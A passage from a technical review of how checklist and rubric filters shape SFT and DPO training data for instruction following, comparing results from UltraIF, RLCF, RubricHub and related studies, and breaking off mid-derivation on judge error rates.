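| 4 and 3 | 1 | 74.09 | 33.38 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 74.60 | 33.59 |
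| Before training | – | 71.71 | 27.77 |

When the chosen response was flawless, varying the rejected response changed IFEval scores by about five points. For any given gap between the chosen and rejected responses, replacing the flawless response with one that missed a constraint changed scores on either test by at most two points, usually raising them.

The small differences at equal gaps probably don't mean much. With independently sampled responses, pairs with a flawed chosen response did better in 20 of 24 comparisons, counting training prompts with four and five constraints and all four test sets. But when Kim and colleagues built pairs in which both responses begin with the same text, pairs with a flawless chosen response did better in 20 of 24. Each set of 24 comparisons comes from only six pairs of trained models. Results also vary between experiments, so scores are only safe to compare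 within the same experiment. Training on pairs whose responses met 4 and 3 constraints gave 74.09 on IFEval in the experiment comparing gaps but 76.74 in another, possibly because the amount of training data differed.

In this setting, DPO depended more on the gap between the two responses' scores than on whether the chosen response was flawless. Requiring the chosen response to pass every check would have excluded the 3-and-0 pairs, which were about as useful as the 4-and-1 pairs, while keeping the 4-and-3 pairs, which were among the least useful.

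The experiment doesn't show that badly flawed chosen responses would work, because the flawed ones it used missed only one constraint out of four or five. It didn't test, for example, pairs whose chosen response met two constraints and whose rejected response met none. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to chosen responses that are "reasonably correct". Before training, the model met about 72% of the individual constraints in the new four-constraint prompts, so a response that meets three out of four is close to the model's usual standard, although the training constraints may have been easier or harder than the test ones.

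### Is SFT more sensitive than DPO?

SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole of each kept response, so training on a party invitation without a date makes undated invitations more likely. This is a good reason to filter SFT examples more strictly than DPO pairs.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this asymmetry. The researchers took a standard preference dataset and removed all responses from models about as strong as, or stronger than, the ones they wanted to train. SFT on the remaining chosen responses, which taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate weaker models, lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs, which taught it the difference between a weak response and a weaker one, raised the average slightly, to 64.5.

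Kim and colleagues' data give less support to strictness, even for SFT. They fine-tuned one model on responses that met all four constraints in their prompts and another on responses that met four out of five. The two models scored 74.77 and 74.75 on IFEval. They trained on different prompts, so this isn't a clean test of whether the unmet constraint mattered, but the flawed examples did no visible harm. SFT achieved little in either case. On the new four-constraint prompts, the model scored 27.77 before training, 28.17 after SFT on the flawless responses and 36.68 after DPO on pairs with flawless chosen responses.

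The all-pass rule is therefore less clearly needed for DPO than for SFT. However, the argument for using it in SFT is based more on the form of the loss and on responses from much weaker models than on a direct test of responses that miss one constraint.

### Mixed gaps and shared openings

A developer who accepts only pairs with large gaps throws away many usable ones. Kim and colleagues tested whether mixing in smaller gaps does harm, using pairs whose two responses shared an opening. They replaced some of the rejected responses with better ones and kept the dataset the same size. With four constraints per prompt, the IFEval score was 78.49 when the chosen responses met all four and the rejected responses met one. It rose to 79.77 when some rejected responses met two, and to 79.97 when some met two and others met three.

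With five constraints per prompt, the same kind of mixing made little difference. The IFEval score went from 78.88 to 78.50 and then 78.47, while the score on the new five-constraint prompts fell from 21.88 to 21.29 before rising to 22.63. Kim and colleagues' abstract says a mixture often performs best, which is a generous reading of these results. A more cautious reading is that small-gap pairs, which performed worst when used alone, do little harm in a mixture, so a developer who is short of data could still use them.

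The shared openings came from Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes a response in stages, producing four continuations at each stage. It completes each continuation several times, and the search uses the scores of the completed responses to decide which branch to extend. Two completions that branch from the same point share the text before it. Kim and colleagues selected such pairs by the number of constraints met, as before.

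When the two responses in a pair share an opening, the terms for the shared tokens cancel in the DPO loss, so only the text after the branching point affects the loss. DPO therefore cannot learn from accidental differences in how the responses begin.

The benefit was largest where the gap was smallest. These are the IFEval scores for training prompts with four constraints:

| Constraints met by chosen and rejected response | Independent samples | Shared opening |
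|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 4 and 2 | 78.86 | 79.68 |
| 4 and 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 |
| 3 and 0 | 80.06 | 79.39 |
| 3 and 1 | 80.06 | 79.94 |
| 3 and 2 | 77.52 | 77.89 |

With pairs whose responses met 4 and 3 constraints, the score on new four-constraint prompts also rose, from 35.02 to 39.05. One plausible explanation is that two independent responses differ in dozens of accidental ways, which can obscure a difference of one constraint but not a difference of three. The pattern isn't perfect, since the gain on IFEval was much smaller with pairs that met 3 and 2. Kim and colleagues concluded that tree search isn't worth the extra effort in ordinary settings but may help when quality is hard to measure. Sampling more responses improved results only up to about 32 independent samples per prompt.

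### Evidence that the chosen response matters more

Other research on DPO reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) saw little change when they held the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. When they held the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones, the trained models improved consistently. Better chosen responses helped even when the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses stayed the same.

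Their theoretical argument starts from the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If the two halves of each pair are independent draws, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If a developer replaces one kind of bad rejected response with another, and neither kind ever appears among the chosen responses, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency hardly changes for the responses that do get chosen. The resulting model should therefore hardly change either.

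But Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show how the rejected response can dominate training. In their example, the chosen response starts with probability 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 adds only 0.92 to the difference between the log-probabilities. Lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and lowering it further increases the difference without limit.

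This may be what went wrong in UltraIF's third round of DPO. The chosen responses came from a filter built on the checklist, but they became less likely than they were under the reference model, so even flawless chosen responses don't guarantee that DPO moves the model towards them. The score on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks fell from 47.2 to 45.7 between the second and third rounds, and switching to a different loss raised it to 49.5.

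The size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses may partly explain the conflict between Pan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO learns nothing when the two responses are nearly alike, and a gap of one constraint may be almost that small. In the four-constraint comparison, widening the gap from one to two raised the score on new four-constraint prompts by more than four points, while widening it from two to three made little difference. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already wide, making the rejected responses worse would have added little. But with five constraints, the gains continued at about the same rate up to a gap of three, so gap size can't be the whole explanation.

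Geng and colleagues offer a way to combine the two views. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose training relied on much stronger models to write and judge the data. The chosen responses had to be at least nearly as good as what the trained model could already produce. Above that level, the quality gap between the paired responses mattered most. Kim and colleagues' flawed responses, which met three of four constraints, would probably have been good enough to meet that requirement.

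The comparison is loose because "gap" has two meanings. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in capability between the models that wrote the two responses from the gap in quality between the responses themselves. Geng and colleagues varied the capability gap, so the worse response may have been labeled as preferred in some of their pairs. Kim and colleagues controlled the quality gap, which a checklist also measures, so their experiment is the closer guide to filtering.

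This is only one experiment, on one model with 8 billion parameters. Code could check all of its constraints, and most concern form. Failing to capitalise the vowels in a note doesn't make it a worse note, whereas omitting the date does. Code also counts constraints exactly, while a language model judge can make mistakes. A single wrong answer may produce a gap of one, but a gap of three would take several, which is another reason to prefer large gaps outside this setting. RLCF's pairs did improve a 7-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks, which shows that judged constraints can work without an all-pass requirement. But *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* doesn't compare those pairs with pairs whose chosen responses passed every question.

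### What else differs between the two responses

When the gap is large, the two responses often also differ in ways the checklist doesn't measure. A response that meets one constraint out of four may have drifted off topic, stopped early, switched language or, like candidate D, adopted the style of an official notice. DPO doesn't separate these differences from the ones the checklist measured, so the model can learn from all of them.

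Length is the obvious example. Longer responses have more room for required content, so on some prompts they will tend to meet more constraints. Suppose each additional constraint met comes with 20 extra words on average. The chosen response will then be about 20 words longer in pairs with a gap of one and about 60 words longer in pairs with a gap of three. Accidental differences unrelated to the constraints don't grow with the gap. A wider gap therefore strengthens the training signal about the constraints relative to these accidental differences, but it also strengthens the signal about length.

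DPO can exaggerate such a lesson, even when the imbalance in the data is modest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in UltraIF, the exponent in Pan and colleagues' formula is 10. If 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones are long, the two sets are otherwise alike, and the reference model writes long responses half the time, then the policy that minimises the loss would write them about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that policy.

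Geng and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. They trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, and it then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the number to 4.4. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO left the number almost unchanged at 6.1. No training response had anywhere near 81 headings, so DPO had taught the model to increase the number of headings rather than match the examples. The same could happen with length if the preferred responses were usually longer.

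There are few measurements of such side effects for checklist-filtered pairs. Kim and colleagues report how many constraints the responses met but not how long they were. The evidence from RLCF is indirect. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge compares a model's responses with another model's, RLCF raised the win rate by 2.7 points, but by only 0.9 points after an adjustment for length, so part of the gain may have come from longer responses. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the gain rose from 3.3 to 5.6 points after an adjustment for style, which suggests that it didn't come simply from longer or more heavily formatted responses.

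The most direct measurements come from a related task, summarising hospital stays. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. Their verifier, a language model, checked each claim in a summary against the patient's records, much as a judge checks each constraint. A summary can avoid unsupported claims by making very few claims, so they required the two summaries in a pair to contain similar numbers of claims. Their scoring formula also rewarded coverage and penalised repetition.

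They then removed those controls and kept the same prompts and candidates:

| | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| *In the training pairs* | | |
| Extra unsupported claims in the rejected summary | 4.28 | 4.75 |
| Claims in the chosen summary, relative to the rejected one | +0.13 | −1.56 |
| Characters in the chosen summary, relative to the rejected one | +17 | −8 |
| *After training* | | |
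| Unsupported claims, according to the original verifier | 1.34% | 1.56% |
| Unsupported claims, according to GPT-4o | 7.39% | 8.56% |
| Supported claims per summary, according to GPT-4o | 13.11 | 12.36 |
| Share of repeated text | 0.018 | 0.090 |

Without the controls, the gap was larger and the trained model was worse. The chosen and rejected summaries differed in how much they claimed, but their lengths differed by only a few characters on average, so a check on length alone would have missed the problem. The original verifier also measured only a slight deterioration, which would have given a developer who relied on it little warning. Liu and colleagues removed several controls at once, so the mismatch in claims may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that pairs with a larger measured gap can be worse training data when the measurement leaves out something important.

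Researchers disagree about how much the two halves of a pair should differ. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one group of methods that maximises the difference in quality and another that keeps differences minimal. It also derives an ideal source of rejected responses for the case where the chosen ones come from the reference model. The condition amounts to

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta},$$

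where $\pi^*$ is the model that the developer hopes to end up with. Take a response that should become ten times more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it needs to be only about 21% rarer among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, relative to a response whose probability should stay the same. In theory, then, training doesn't need extreme contrasts. But the derivation concerns the policy that minimises the loss, whereas Kim and colleagues trained for a single pass at a low learning rate. In a short run, large gaps may win simply because they move the model further.

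Some methods try to build pairs that differ in which constraints they meet but in little else. *SPaR* (2024) starts from a response that fails and has a model revise it until it passes, so the two versions share most of their text. A single revision often doesn't succeed, so the method searches a tree of successive revisions. For the party invitation, it might take B and cut 20 words. The resulting pair would have a gap of only one constraint, but the two notes would differ in almost nothing except whether they met the word limit.

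## How much does the filter improve the trained model?

The most direct test is an ablation in which An and colleagues removed UltraIF's question filter and ran SFT on responses that no judge had checked. Performance fell by 3.35 to 5.36 points, with larger drops when the instructions had more constraints. Adding constraints to the instructions had a smaller effect, improving the trained model by 0.73 to 1.66 points, with the best results after three rounds of additions.

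It makes sense that the filter matters more for harder instructions. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then violates at least one constraint in 5% of responses to instructions with one constraint and about 14% of responses to instructions with three. Without a filter, all of these faulty responses become training examples.

The reported decimals overstate how precisely the effect is known. An and colleagues' text gives a range without naming the benchmarks behind it, and it doesn't give the sizes of the two training sets or the number of training runs. The number of runs matters because training the same model again would add variation to scores that are already noisy. IFEval, one of their main benchmarks, has only about 500 prompts, so a score near 54% has a standard error of about two points. If they kept every response for the unfiltered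 model, that model also had more data, which would make the filter's advantage more impressive.

Even with equal amounts of data, the ablation couldn't show why the filter helped, because filtering changes the mix of prompts as well as the quality of the responses. The ablation also covers only SFT, and it compares the question-based filter with no filter, so it gives no reason to prefer the questions to a reward model or a single overall rating.

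Dong and colleagues ran a similar ablation on AutoIF, which filters with verifier programs. Removing every quality check lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 2.2 points on IFEval's prompts and 2.6 points on FollowBench. However, some of those checks apply to the instructions and the programs, so filtering the responses can account for only part of the drop. Of the individual checks, removing the one that tests whether programs and their test cases agree lowered scores the most.

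Dong and colleagues also varied how strictly they checked responses. AutoIF generates several programs for each constraint, and the trained model did best when at least 80% of them had to accept a response. A stricter threshold lowered performance, which they attribute to the loss of data. The programs were also written by a language model, so when only one rejects a response, that program may be wrong.

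### Controlled comparisons with agents

Experiments on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, show more clearly how much of the improvement comes from the filter. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of attempts to build 3D scenes with code. On the BlenderWorld benchmark, the model scored 53.02 before training, 63.86 after training on randomly chosen attempts, and 70.13 after training on attempts that had passed a rubric filter. The filter contributed about 6 of the 17 points gained.

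The filter raised the average score across three benchmarks by 3.12 points for this model and 7.11 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. Weaker models may benefit more, although the two models also come from different Qwen generations.

Selection mattered even more in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which compared two training sets of equal size for a coding agent. A critic, a model trained with the help of rubrics to predict success, chose one set, and the other was random. After training on the random set, the agent scored 46.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. This was 0.4 points below its starting score. The agent scored higher with the critic's set than with the random one.

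Neither study tests a checklist written for a single instruction, so both are indirect evidence about verification questions. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a more distant setting. It added a judging and filtering step to synthetic instructions for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. With the smaller of two datasets, accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 30.1% to 31.7% on standard questions but fell from 20.2% to 19.2% on hard ones. With the larger dataset, neither score changed by more than 0.3 points, though a rating of multi-turn conversation rose from 3.6 to 3.9.

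### How much of UltraIF's gain comes from the filter?

UltraIF's main results measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including its new instructions. The next table shows models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, which had no prior instruction training. The supervisor is the larger or smaller Llama model that helped produce the training data. IFEval scores are the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint under strict checking, and FollowBench scores are the share of individual constraints met.

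| Training | Supervisor | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF, 10,000 SFT examples | 70B | 47.13 | 80.62 | 60.41 |
| UltraIF, 10,000 SFT examples | 70B | 53.97 | 81.91 | 59.50 |
| The same, then DPO on 8,000 pairs | 70B | 58.22 | 83.56 | 59.99 |
| UltraIF, 10,000 SFT examples | 8B | 55.82 | 77.78 | 55.88 |
| UltraIF, 175,000 SFT examples | 8B | 69.87 | 79.20 | 59.93 |
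| The same, then DPO on 20,000 pairs | 8B | 71.35 | 80.70 | 62.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison | – | 69.13 | 81.33 | 63.41 |

The Llama model scored 43.99 on IFEval after SFT on 10,000 ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and 10 points more after UltraIF's SFT. If the ablation's range of 3.35 to 5.36 points applied here, the filter would account for between a third and a half of that difference, and the new prompts and responses for the rest. This is only a rough estimate, since An and colleagues don't tie the range to IFEval or to this amount of data. UltraIF's lead of almost 7 points over AutoIF on IFEval doesn't measure the value of filtering, because both methods filter, and they use different instructions and kinds of constraints.

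The score of 71.35 comes from a different series of experiments than the score of 58.22. That series used the 8-billion-parameter supervisor. Increasing the SFT data from 10,000 to 175,000 examples while keeping the same kind of filter added 14 points, and the final DPO stage added 1.5. The larger dataset also drew on more sources and included multi-turn conversations. It's hard to say how much the conversations helped, because the gains in An and colleagues' table on this point don't match the scores beside them. For example, the table lists a rise from 77.78 to 79.86 on InFoBench as a gain of 1.18.

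An and colleagues say that their best model catches up with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained on far more data. The claim is fair for IFEval, and the model is only about a point behind on InFoBench, FollowBench and LiveBench. It is further behind in long conversations, scoring 46.86 against Llama's 51.26 on the third turn of Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in several languages.

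### When a model trains on its own responses

An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data it had generated itself. Its scores rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points on IFEval and by 2.29 on FollowBench. AutoIF did something similar with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose IFEval score rose from 77.8 to 80.2 after SFT.

These gains are informative because SFT on a model's own unfiltered responses should achieve almost nothing. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of the log-probability of each example. When the examples come from the model itself, that gradient averages to zero:

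$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so no change in the parameters can raise them all. If only passing responses remain, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log p(x),$$

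where $p(x)$ is again the probability that a response passes. The first steps of training on filtered data therefore make the model more likely to pass the checklist, and that direction comes entirely from the filter.

Some of the gain might have appeared without any filtering, because An and colleagues prompted the model to follow the constraints strictly when it generated the responses. Training on those responses without that instruction in the prompt can teach the model to behave as if the instruction were always there.

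### What went wrong in the third round of DPO

For preference learning, An and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with the 70-billion-parameter supervisor. Each round used harder instructions than the last, with the previous round's model as the reference model.

| | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 53.97 | 22.29 | 42.2 |
| Round 1 | 55.45 | 24.38 | 42.2 |
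| Round 2 | 55.08 | 26.28 | 47.2 |
| Round 3 with DPO | 56.75 | 26.11 | 45.7 |
| Round 3 with NCA | 58.22 | 26.55 | 49.5 |

In the third round, the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell below zero. A response's reward is its shift multiplied by $\beta$, or $\beta\, s_\theta(y)$, so the model was becoming less likely to write the responses that had passed the filter. DPO's loss can still fall when this happens, as long as the margin widens.

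An and colleagues replaced DPO in that round with noise contrastive estimation (NCA), which also takes account of each reward separately. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma(r_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_r)\Big].$$

The sum of the two loss terms that contain $r_c$ is lowest when $r_c = \log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss therefore pushes $r_c$, the chosen response's value, toward a positive target, while the last term lowers the corresponding value for the rejected response.

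The rewards in a pair with 1 and −1 differ by 2, as do those in a pair with −1 and −3, so the DPO loss is 0.13 for both pairs, far below its starting value of 0.69. The NCA loss starts at 1.39. It falls to 1.13 for the first pair but rises to 1.49 for the second, where both responses have become less likely than they were before training.

The new loss added 1.5 points on IFEval and 3.8 on LiveBench compared with a third round of DPO. The IFEval gain is about a third of the total from preference learning, and it came from the loss, not the filter. An and colleagues changed the loss because scores on Multi-IF and LiveBench were falling, so the final results on those two benchmarks may slightly overstate the model's performance.

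### The same judge with and without a checklist

UltraIF's DPO experiments all use the questions to decide which response is better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also tests other methods. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, which they scored in several ways. The closest comparison with RLCF used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and almost the same prompt, but no checklist, and the judge gave each response 25 overall ratings from 0 to 100. Other versions scored the responses with one of two reward models, Skywork or ArmoRM. The researchers also tried SFT on responses written by the 72-billion-parameter model.

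| | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| SFT on the larger model's responses | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
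| DPO, checklist (RLCF) | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on the judge's overall ratings lowered the score on every benchmark in the table. When the same judge used checklists, the trained model scored 3.6 to 8.0 points higher than the model trained on overall ratings, including 84.1 against 76.1 on InFoBench. The overall ratings could miss large differences in quality. In the Spanish translation example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and the jumble of fragments in several languages.

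This comparison is good evidence that separate questions help, though the two methods differed in other ways. RLCF used verifier programs, but without them it still scored 3.5 points higher on FollowBench than the judge without a checklist. RLCF used 25 ratings for each question, while the judge used 25 for the whole response, so some of the advantage may come from averaging more ratings. Each method also chose its own training pairs, so the mix of prompts may have differed.

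RLCF's advantage over the reward models is narrower. Training with Skywork gave a slightly higher score than RLCF on Arena-Hard and a much higher one on AlpacaEval, where it still led by 41.5 to 37.1 after an adjustment for length. These two benchmarks measure how much a judge likes a response overall more than whether it follows particular constraints. Training with Skywork lowered the score on IFEval by 4.5 points and on FollowBench by 1.9. Only RLCF improved scores on every benchmark, but its gain on IFEval's strict measure was 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

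Skywork is also better than checklist scores at recognising good responses. On the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, it agreed with the known preference 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for checklist scores. The gap was wider on safety, at 93.0% against 71.4%. The RLCF researchers warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. Although Skywork was more accurate overall, training with it didn't produce a model that was better at following constraints.

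RLCF did less well when it started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training. On FollowBench, it raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary SFT on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8%. At the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, SFT reached 40.3% and RLCF only 28.3%. A likely reason is that RLCF uses the better of two responses from the starting model, which may still be poor, while SFT on WildChat uses responses from ChatGPT. RLCF still scored higher than SFT on IFEval and InFoBench.

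### Using rubrics to filter and to reward

A developer can also use the same questions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. In RubricHub, Li and colleagues tested filtered SFT, reinforcement learning, and the two in sequence. These are some of their results for Qwen3-14B-Base, next to Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model:

| | Base | Filtered SFT | Reinforcement learning | Both in sequence | Qwen's version |
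|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 85.6 |
| IFBench (constraints) | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 46.7 |
| CreateWriting-V3 (fiction) | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Arena-Hard V2 (chat) | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 21.0 |

Filtered SFT raised the IFEval score by 30.5 points, but Li and colleagues report no model fine-tuned on unfiltered responses, so the filter's share of that gain is unknown. GPT-5.1 wrote the training responses, and a base model would learn a great deal from imitating them even without filtering.

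The experiment that varies the number of candidates comes closest to a control, because with one candidate per query there is nothing to choose between. If it started from the same 14-billion-parameter base model, about 21 of the 26 points gained on HealthBench required no choice between candidates, and choosing the best of 12 added about 5.

Reinforcement learning did better than filtered SFT on eight of the nine benchmarks, all except creative writing. One advantage is that it uses the scores of all eight responses it samples for each query, while the filter keeps only the best candidate. But the two methods didn't have equal resources. The SFT stage trained one model on 30,000 examples, while reinforcement learning drew on a dataset of about 110,000 queries. Reinforcement learning also produced a separate model for each subject area, so its scores of 92.6 on IFEval and 69.3 on HealthBench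 belong to different models.

Filtered SFT still helped when done before reinforcement learning. It raised the final score by 7.6 points on IFEval and 14.3 on IFBench, but only 3.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains from adding reinforcement learning. They wrote 30,000 instructions with unusually many constraints and had several language models vote on the best response to each. They ran SFT on those responses, then reinforcement learning with the share of constraints met as the reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning raised the share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint from 57.10% to 61.76%, but added only about a point on IFEval. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

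### Checking the answer or the whole response

For tasks with a known answer, developers can check whether the final answer is right instead of using a rubric. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, compared the two filters on questions about images. For each filter, they started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it with the same DPO recipe, sampling 32 responses per prompt from the model itself.

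| | Diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Visual reasoning (M3CoT) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Outcome-based filter | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric-based filter | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The model trained with the rubric-based filter scored almost 7 points higher than the one trained with the outcome-based filter, but only 1.55 points higher than the untrained model. Most of the 7-point gap exists because training with the outcome-based filter made the model worse. That filter looks only at the final answer, so it would accept a response that reached the correct answer through a misread chart or faulty reasoning. This could explain why the outcome-based pairs were less useful, though it doesn't fully explain why they made the model so much worse.

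Their rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones. A chosen response must earn full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit, and a rejected response must clearly fail at least one of them. The two scores must also differ by a minimum number of points. This is stricter than picking the higher-scoring response but more lenient than the all-pass rule, since a chosen response can miss additional criteria.

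Yu and colleagues tested these rules on a broader benchmark of their own, where the full method scored 61.01:

| Change to the method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01 |
| Random pairs above the minimum difference | 60.76 |
| Smallest differences above the minimum | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing a response | 59.34 |
| One round of DPO instead of three | 59.27 |
| No requirements on essential criteria | 58.36 |

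Dropping the requirements on essential criteria lowered the score the most, to below the untrained model's 59.48. The size of the score difference mattered less once every pair had to exceed the minimum. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that pairs with very small score differences are poor training data, but it suggests that the quality of the chosen response matters more than their experiment indicated.

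Work on coding agents provides some further support for selecting training examples by more than their outcome. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which selecting examples with rubrics significantly outperformed selecting them by final test results. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines the two methods. A judge uses rubrics to choose between candidate actions at each step, and the completed attempt enters the training data only if it also passes the final test.

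### Benchmarks that resemble the filter

Several of these benchmarks score responses much as the filters do. A language model answers InFoBench's yes/no questions and checks many of FollowBench's constraints. If language-model judges tend to accept a certain kind of superficial answer, training could teach a model to write such answers, and its benchmark scores would rise.

This can't explain UltraIF's results at 10,000 examples. Its largest gains were on IFEval and Multi-IF, which check constraints with code. On InfoBench, its SFT model scored 81.91, barely more than the 81.56 from training on ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and on FollowBench there was no gain.

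RLCF shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 6.0 points on InFoBench and almost none on IFEval's strict measure. This looks more suspicious because RLCF's checklists resemble InFoBench, though ArmoRM gained nearly as much there (5.4 points) without using a checklist.

The concern is strongest for RubricHub. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench and 86.2 on ResearchQA, which covers scholarly questions, beating GPT-5 by 2.1 and 8.6 points. Both benchmarks use rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions with fixed answers, the model scored 58.5 against GPT-5's 85.7. It had probably learned to write the thorough, well-organised answers that rubrics reward, without acquiring anything like GPT-5's knowledge. Li and colleagues also took some training queries from ResearchQA, so the model had practised on similar questions.

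### Mathematics, code and conversation

Training on constraints can also affect abilities that the filter doesn't test. UltraIF's effects outside instruction following were mixed:

| | Code (HumanEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF | 46.34 | 51.50 | 9.20 |
| UltraIF, 10,000 SFT examples | 43.90 | 48.60 | 12.20 |
| The same, then DPO | 47.56 | 48.10 | 16.00 |
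| UltraIF, 175,000 SFT examples | 52.44 | 66.70 | 16.00 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.49 | 68.00 | 31.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.24 | 80.80 | 18.30 |

The best UltraIF model was well ahead of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in conversation, but about 10 points behind in code and 13 in mathematics. An and colleagues say that DPO consistently improved results in all these areas, but the mathematics score fell slightly in the smaller experiment. They give no scores for the base model before training, so we can't tell from the table whether UltraIF made the model worse at mathematics or improved it less than Meta's training did.

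RECAST offers a more direct comparison because Guo and colleagues also trained models on the original dataset from which they built their instructions. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.13 after SFT on the original data and 39.91 after SFT on the new data. Reinforcement learning then raised the lower score to 46.94. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.68 after SFT on the original data and 37.39 after SFT on the new data. Reinforcement learning raised the lower score to 38.47, still slightly below the score from the original data.

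AutoIF largely avoided such losses. After SFT and DPO, Qwen2-7B scored 72.3 in mathematics, up from 71.1, and 58.2 in code, almost unchanged from 58.1. Dong and colleagues credit the ordinary ShareGPT data they included alongside the constraints.

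## What do the judge's mistakes do to the filtered data?

A judge's false positives leave responses that violate a constraint in the training data. Its false negatives discard responses that meet every constraint, which mostly makes the dataset smaller.

### How clean is the accepted set?

Suppose a response meets each of its $k$ constraints with probability $p$. The judge answers yes with probability $t$ when the response meets the constraint and with probability $f$ when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a yes is correct with probability

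$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Under the all-pass rule, an accepted response has received $k$ yeses. If the response meets or misses each constraint independently of the others, and the judge's errors are independent too, the probability that all $k$ yeses are correct is

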